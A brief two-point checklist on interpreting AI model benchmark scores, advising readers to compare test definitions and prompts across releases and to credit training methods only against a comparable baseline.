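- Before following a score from one release to the next, compare the test's name, its definition, the system prompt and the revision date.
- Credit a training method with a gain only if the developer trained a comparable model without it.
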